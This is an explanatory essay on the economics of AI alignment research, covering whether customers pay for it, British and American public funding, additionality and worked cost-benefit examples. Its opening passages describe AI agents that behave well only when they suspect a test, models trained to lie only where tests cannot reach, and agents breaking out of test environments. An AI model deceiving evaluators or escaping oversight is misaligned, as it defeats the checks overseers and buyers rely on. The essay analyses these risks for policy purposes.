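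If the agent can also tell when it is being tested, and behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a buyer learns no more from trying ten million tasks than from trying ten. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road. Drivers couldn't feel the difference, and the people who breathed the fumes weren't the ones buying the cars.

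The disagreement is therefore largely about whether dangerous behaviour would first show up in small, visible ways. If systems that would deceive people about important things also tend to deceive them about trivial ones, customers will complain early and developers will have to find the cause. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Agents broke out of test environments long before they could do catastrophic damage, and developers responded with pauses and new monitoring. But those agents left records that investigators could read. A more capable system might misbehave only when it expected to leave none, and nobody can tell from current sales how likely that is.

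Fixing the visible problems could even make matters worse. If a developer trains a model against every lie its tests catch, it may end up with a model that doesn't lie or one that lies only where the tests don't reach. Both would score the same and sell equally well. Telling them apart requires interpretability research and experiments on models trained to deceive, and customers don't ask for either. A developer that does this work and finds deception has to hold back a product its customers would have liked, and may have created evidence for a lawsuit, while a rival that never looked can go on selling.

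## Does the commercial return justify national funding?

Customers won't pay for research whose benefits they can't see, so some alignment research needs other funding. Several advocates want governments to provide it, and they cite the research that customers have already paid for as evidence.

### The advocates' case

Judd Rosenblatt made this argument in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, a Wall Street Journal opinion article published in June 2025. Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, credited RLHF with making language models useful and adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI. He wanted the United States to put far more resources into alignment research.

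The figure in the trillions is hard to trace to any calculation. Habryka, who was trying to show that RLHF had a large effect, credited it with about $5 billion or more of extra investment. Investment is not the same as the value of an industry, but a figure in the trillions seems to rest on crediting RLHF with most of what AI companies are worth. Much of that value came from larger models, cheaper computing and a free chat interface.

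AE Studio's early 2025 essay *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* suggests that government offer grants, free computing and preferential contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods or show that they have tested new ones. It also calls for programmes like those of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, to test unorthodox ideas and publish partial results. AE Studio does this kind of research itself, so it could benefit from the grants. The company also thinks the economic argument is politically useful, and warns that public support may fade if advocates keep describing alignment as a tax.

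The company's longer writings offer more evidence than the newspaper article. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an earlier post, begins with a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities "should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that alignment research and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. A reader pointed out that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be tiny, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. A researcher could reject both statements and still think that alignment research is rarely profitable.

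The post also cites o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, as the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both capability and alignment. It reports a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. But another reader noted that OpenAI neither confirms nor denies in its public documents that it trained o1 this way, so the improvement may have had a different cause. A third reader objected that usefulness and alignment are "2 measures of a similar thing" in the post's comparison of GPT-4 with its base model. A model that ignores instructions scores badly on both.

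AE Studio later listed ten studies in which a safety technique also improved performance. At least four of them are mainly ways to solve maths, common-sense or planning problems better. In one, the model generates many candidate solutions, combines them and refines the results, which developers would want whether or not it was called alignment. Another study, by Lin and colleagues, used model merging to reduce the losses that RLHF caused in tasks such as translation. This made the alignment tax smaller but doesn't show that it is negative. The list also includes better examples, such as a small model that corrects a larger one's answers, making them more helpful and less harmful.

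AE Studio concedes that not every technique will be profitable, and the earlier post calls it a real concern that people might pass off capability gains as alignment work. The post is most persuasive about how safety techniques spread. It argues that the leading developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, probably not because they worried about disaster. If researchers found a technique that lowered severe risk and also improved the product, even a careless developer would adopt it without a regulator forcing it to. On this version of the argument, the government only has to fund the discovery of such techniques, because companies will pay to adopt them.

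### What governments say they are buying

The British government has made the most explicit economic case for alignment research. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described trust as one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, and said that solving alignment would remove this barrier and maintain Britain's "competitive edge". Researchers could get up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million of computing. Private investors could also fund start-ups that sell alignment products.

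By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, again said that a lack of trust in AI was holding back its adoption.

Rosenblatt's claim was about how much alignment had added to the value of AI itself, while British ministers argued that hospitals, offices and other users would gain if people trusted AI enough to use it. The evidence for the ministers' claim is thin. Managers say in surveys that they worry about inaccuracy and security, but large companies kept adopting agents quickly while those weaknesses were well known. Trust may matter more in public services, where a single scandal can end a project.

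In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said that the security spending package would give investors "confidence to build here" and help drive adoption. The Budget document, which Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) quotes, said that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure".

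The more obvious reason for the funding was fear of attacks and accidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Budget also gave £40 million to a new unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

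Only part of this money will pay for alignment research. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, puts the spending on AI security at more than £415 million. Of that, £165 million is for defence against biological threats and £130 million is for two cyber-defence projects. The £120 million for the institute must also cover its testing of models. techUK had asked for more money for the institute, so its members presumably expect to benefit from the work, or at least prefer that taxpayers fund it.

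The institute already had about £66 million a year before the Budget, while its American counterpart had $10 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

Another economic argument from British ministers concerns AI assurance, the business of testing and certifying AI systems for other companies. The government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) forecast that the British market for these services could grow several times over by 2035, which might create jobs and exports. But the fees are a cost to the companies that pay them, so a larger market doesn't automatically benefit the country. If alignment research made AI systems reliable enough to need less checking, the assurance market would shrink and the country would be better off.

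The United States has used almost the opposite reasoning. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan includes a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Breaking Defense quotes its explanation that developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Under the plan, DARPA is to lead a research programme with the National Science Foundation and CAISI.

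In DARPA's AI Forge programme, universities do the research with access to the large models and computing power that they usually lack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme on the grounds that the problems it covers "lack immediate commercial payoff", so companies leave them underfunded. The programme is meant to complement commercial research, and DARPA hopes that early results will make it less risky for companies to invest in the same directions later. On a separate page, DARPA also hypothesises that shared early research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies.

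AI Forge's list of problems mixes research that companies would probably do anyway with research they probably wouldn't. One project aims to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for help. In the earlier example of a worker checking an agent's output, this ability was worth more to the customer than halving the number of failures, so developers have a strong reason to work on it. Another project would develop tests whose results hold up even when an agent has learned to recognise that it is being tested. Few customers would know to ask for such tests. Eight leading AI companies helped to choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. They know what they are neglecting, but they also have an interest in getting the public to pay for work they already planned to do.

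Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), raised this concern when the Action Plan came out. In IAPS's collection of staff reactions, he welcomed the programme but wanted it to include problems that industry neglects, such as how AI systems interact with one another. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers in that category.

### Why profitable research may not need the state

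The main objection to the advocates' case is that a company will pay for research that makes it money. Economists use the term additionality for the share of publicly funded research that would not have been done without the public money. If a government gives a developer £10 million for work the developer would have done anyway, additionality is zero, however valuable the research turns out to be, because the developer just has £10 million more to spend on something else.

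RLHF is the advocates' best example, but it is also the best example for the objection, because companies paid for its development and no government had to intervene. The more firmly *The case for a negative alignment tax* establishes that firms need such techniques to compete, the weaker the case for subsidising firms to adopt them.

Some of AE Studio's proposals would therefore work much better than others. Contracts and computing credits for firms that use the best alignment methods would mostly reward firms for what they already do. Grants for unorthodox ideas that no company has taken up are much more likely to pay for something new.

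A reader of the post also argued that a company compares alignment research with everything else it could do with the money. If training a larger model would improve its product more cheaply, alignment research has an opportunity cost even if it would improve the product too. This helps the case for public funding, because companies will still pass over some research that has a real commercial return.

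Governments could measure additionality better than they do. The Alignment Project must have narrowly rejected some applicants. If most of them did the work anyway with other money, the grants to similar projects probably changed little, but if most dropped the idea, the grants mattered. It would also help to ask what the companies that pay into the fund would otherwise have done. OpenAI could easily have afforded more than £5.6 million, which is less than two hours' revenue at the rate it later reported to investors. But its own research wouldn't necessarily have replaced work by outside academics. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

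### Why firms may still do too little

Spillovers are the best-known reason for public funding. RLHF is an awkward example for advocates, because OpenAI and Anthropic did the research and published it even though competitors could copy it. A lead of a few months can be worth enough to pay for research that everybody later copies.

Slow or uncertain payoffs are a stronger reason. Suppose a project costs 100 now and will earn its developer 300 in ten years. A company that wants a return of 20% a year on its money values that future income at

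300 / 1.2^10 ≈ 48

and turns the project down. A government that discounts the future at 3.5% a year values it at

300 / 1.035^10 ≈ 213

and would accept. The gap is partly misleading, because companies demand a high return to make up for projects that fail, and a government's projects fail too. A government can spread its bets over many projects, but so can Google. The argument is most convincing where companies are in a race and will not look ten years ahead at all, however good the odds. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge for DARPA, gives a different reason, which has to do with risk and scale. He says that some high-risk research is difficult for either companies or universities to pursue alone, because it requires both "massive scale and deep, mission-driven work".

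Secrecy wastes money. If five developers each spend 100 to find the same fix for a certain kind of hallucination and keep it to themselves, the industry has spent 500 on work that only needed to be done once. A public grant that paid for the work and required publication would save 400. Secrecy also makes it harder for customers to compare products and for outside researchers to check that a safety method works.

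A national government gains less from publication than the world does, because foreign companies can read the papers too. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a new jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop. A grant might have to pay for research that only the developers and a government institute can see.

### Research that costs 100

This example uses invented numbers to show how the answer depends on who benefits. Each project costs 100. The developer is a domestic company, and the government counts only benefits to its own citizens. The severe-risk column shows how much a lower chance of disaster is worth to those citizens.

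| Project | Developer's gain | Others at home | Others abroad | Lower severe risk | Total for the country | Should the government pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Better instruction-following | 150 | 80 | 200 | 0 | 230 | No, the developer will |
| B. Shared tests of agents' honesty | 40 | 90 | 150 | 10 | 140 | Yes |
| C. Open method used mostly abroad | 40 | 30 | 300 | 10 | 80 | Only with other countries |
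| D. Detecting deception in future systems | 5 | 5 | 5 | 130 | 140 | Yes |
| E. Useful method that speeds up a race | 60 | 90 | 150 | −70 | 80 | No |

Project A is the most valuable to the country, but a grant for it achieves nothing because the developer would spend 100 to gain 150 without the government's help. RLHF was in roughly this position in 2022, assuming OpenAI and its rivals would have developed it anyway.

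The developer would lose 60 on project B, so it won't fund the project, although the country as a whole would gain 40. The government doesn't have to cover the full cost. If it offers 61, the developer pays the other 39, earns 40 and is just willing to go ahead.

Project C would cost 100 and be worth 380 to the world but only 80 to the home country, so no government should pay for it alone. If other countries covered half the cost, the home country would pay 50 and gain 80. The Alignment Project, whose backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, makes deals like this easier.

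Project D has almost no commercial value, but a government should still fund it. Project E has the same commercial promise as many alignment techniques, but it brings dangerous systems closer. Habryka worried about this with RLHF, and one reader of the AE Studio post argued that anything that makes AI more valuable encourages companies to build more of it before anyone has solved the harder problem. The table's safety column has to allow negative numbers, or it can't show when a popular technique makes AI more dangerous.

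The developer's nationality also matters. If the developer in project B were foreign, its gain of 40 wouldn't count, and the remaining 100 would only just cover the cost. The leading developers are American, so a British government that counts only gains to its own citizens can't include most of their profits. That may be why British ministers talk about adoption and public trust instead of the earnings of AI companies.

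#### When nobody knows what the developer would have done

Governments can't see the figures in the developer's column, and a company applying for a grant has an incentive to say that it wouldn't do the research without one. Let p be the probability that this is true. Suppose that raising 100 in tax costs citizens 120, because taxes discourage some work and investment.

With a domestic developer, public money that merely replaces private money moves 100 from taxpayers to shareholders and wastes 20. Public money that makes the difference also brings the country the project's total, minus the 100 that the work uses up. For project B the expected gain is

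p × (140 − 100) − 20

which is positive only if p is more than one half. A government that thinks project B would probably go ahead anyway should leave it alone.

With a foreign developer, the replaced money leaves the country. If the project were worth 140 to citizens even without the developer's gain, the expected benefit would be

p × 140 − 120

and p would have to be above about 86%.

If lowering severe risk in project D is worth 1,000 instead of 130, the total for the country rises to 1,010, and with a domestic developer the grant is worthwhile if p is more than about 2%. A grant with a large risk benefit can therefore be worthwhile even if the government is wrong about additionality most of the time. A small error wipes out the gain when the benefit is mainly commercial, and companies are most likely to do those projects themselves.

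### What public research has returned in other fields

Economists have better evidence on public research in general than on alignment research. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied large changes in American federal research budgets since the Second World War. Governments often raise research spending when the economy is already doing well, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore used the historical record to find changes made for other reasons, and tracked productivity for many years afterwards. More non-defence research led to more innovation and, after a long delay, to higher business productivity. They concluded that the government had been spending far too little on this research, but found much weaker evidence of productivity gains from defence research.

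This supports the claim that public research can pay for itself even when no company would have bought it. But the estimate is an average over decades of work at agencies that fund medicine, energy, space and basic science. Few of their grants went to problems on which a handful of very rich companies were already spending heavily. The gains also took years to arrive, while the best AI models change every few months. It is unclear whether AI Forge belongs with the defence research or the rest, since DARPA runs it but universities do the work and the National Science Foundation is a partner. A rise in business productivity also wouldn't show whether research had made a catastrophe less likely.

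In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first released in 2019, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested whether public research money adds to private research or replaces it. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Defence budgets rise and fall for military and political reasons, so the economists could use these changes to see how companies respond to public research money. When the government spent more, companies increased their own research and employed more research staff, so the extra money didn't just raise salaries. Companies in the same industry in other countries also did more research.

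If alignment research worked the same way, the additionality objection would be much weaker, because public money would attract private money instead of replacing it. DARPA hopes AI Forge will lead companies to invest more, which assumes a similar effect.

The effect is probably weaker for alignment research. A company that does military research often expects the government to buy the resulting aircraft or radar, so it has a customer for its own follow-up work. A government that funds a study of deception in AI has not promised to buy anything. Public money can also help companies that struggle to raise money for research, but Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market listing. University researchers lack money and computing power, so a grant to them is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen than a grant to a leading developer is. A university grant might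 attract private money later if a developer took up the idea.

AE Studio's favourite example is the F-16, a light fighter plane whose designers had to overcome military leaders' doubts. The American government paid for the development and bought the planes, so it collected much of the return directly. A government that funded alignment research would collect its return mostly through taxes and better AI in its own offices. The comparison supports using the government's power as a buyer more than it supports grants. If an army refused to buy AI agents that couldn't report their own mistakes, every supplier would have a reason to fix the problem, including those that got no grant.

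The attraction effect could also be unwelcome. If public research on controlling agents led companies to spend more on agents of every kind, an economist would count that as a success. But the country would also have more powerful agents sooner, and research on controlling them might not have kept up.

### The case from lives and losses

A government can justify alignment research without any commercial return, the same way it justifies flood defences. It estimates the deaths and damage the spending will prevent, puts a value on them, and compares that value with the cost.

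In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued that the cost-benefit methods governments already use would justify spending much more on preventing disasters from engineered diseases, nuclear war and AI. Their argument counts only people alive today. Philosophers often defend such spending by pointing to the huge number of people who might live in the future, but voters may not want to pay for that reason, and Thornley and Shulman thought governments should not ask them to.

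Most governments use a figure for how much it is worth spending to prevent one expected death, for example when deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. Suppose a country of 70 million people uses a figure of £2 million. A programme that costs £120 million, the sum that Britain added to its institute's budget, is worthwhile if it prevents 60 expected deaths. It would do that by reducing the chance of a disaster that kills everybody in the country by

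60 / 70,000,000 ≈ 0.0000009

or slightly less than one in a million. Anyone who thinks that the chance of such a disaster is even one in a thousand needs to believe only that the programme removes about a thousandth of it.

The economist Charles Jones (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States accepted a large loss of economic activity to limit a risk of death smaller than some experts' estimates of the risk from AI. His model weighs the value people place on their own lives against the cost of spending. Under many of its assumptions, the best level of spending is far above the current level, again without counting future generations.

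Both arguments are weak on what the money would achieve. Nobody has measured how much a million pounds of alignment research lowers the chance of disaster, and the answer could be zero. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can also justify almost any programme, including useless ones, so the calculation is more useful for comparing programmes than for approving one alone. If a government could lower the risk from engineered diseases ten times as much for the same £120 million, it should do that first.

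Additionality still matters, because public money doesn't reduce risk if developers would have done the research anyway. But they are less likely to do research that lowers severe risk without improving a product, because few customers ask for it. Governments can also leave the work to one another, since a safer American model protects people in Britain too. This free-riding affects the risk argument less than the commercial one. In the example above, the benefits to the home country's citizens are enough to justify the programme.

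The two arguments also favour different projects. A government that wanted the commercial return would choose research close to a product, where results are easy to show within a few years and companies are already working. A government that wanted to save lives would choose research on deception, tests that capable agents can't recognise, and ways to supervise systems more capable than people. Other things being equal, it would still prefer a method that also improves the product, because developers are more likely to use it. If the aim is to save lives, the Alignment Project applications that most need a public grant are the ones no private investor wants to join, provided that reviewers think the research could lower the risk.
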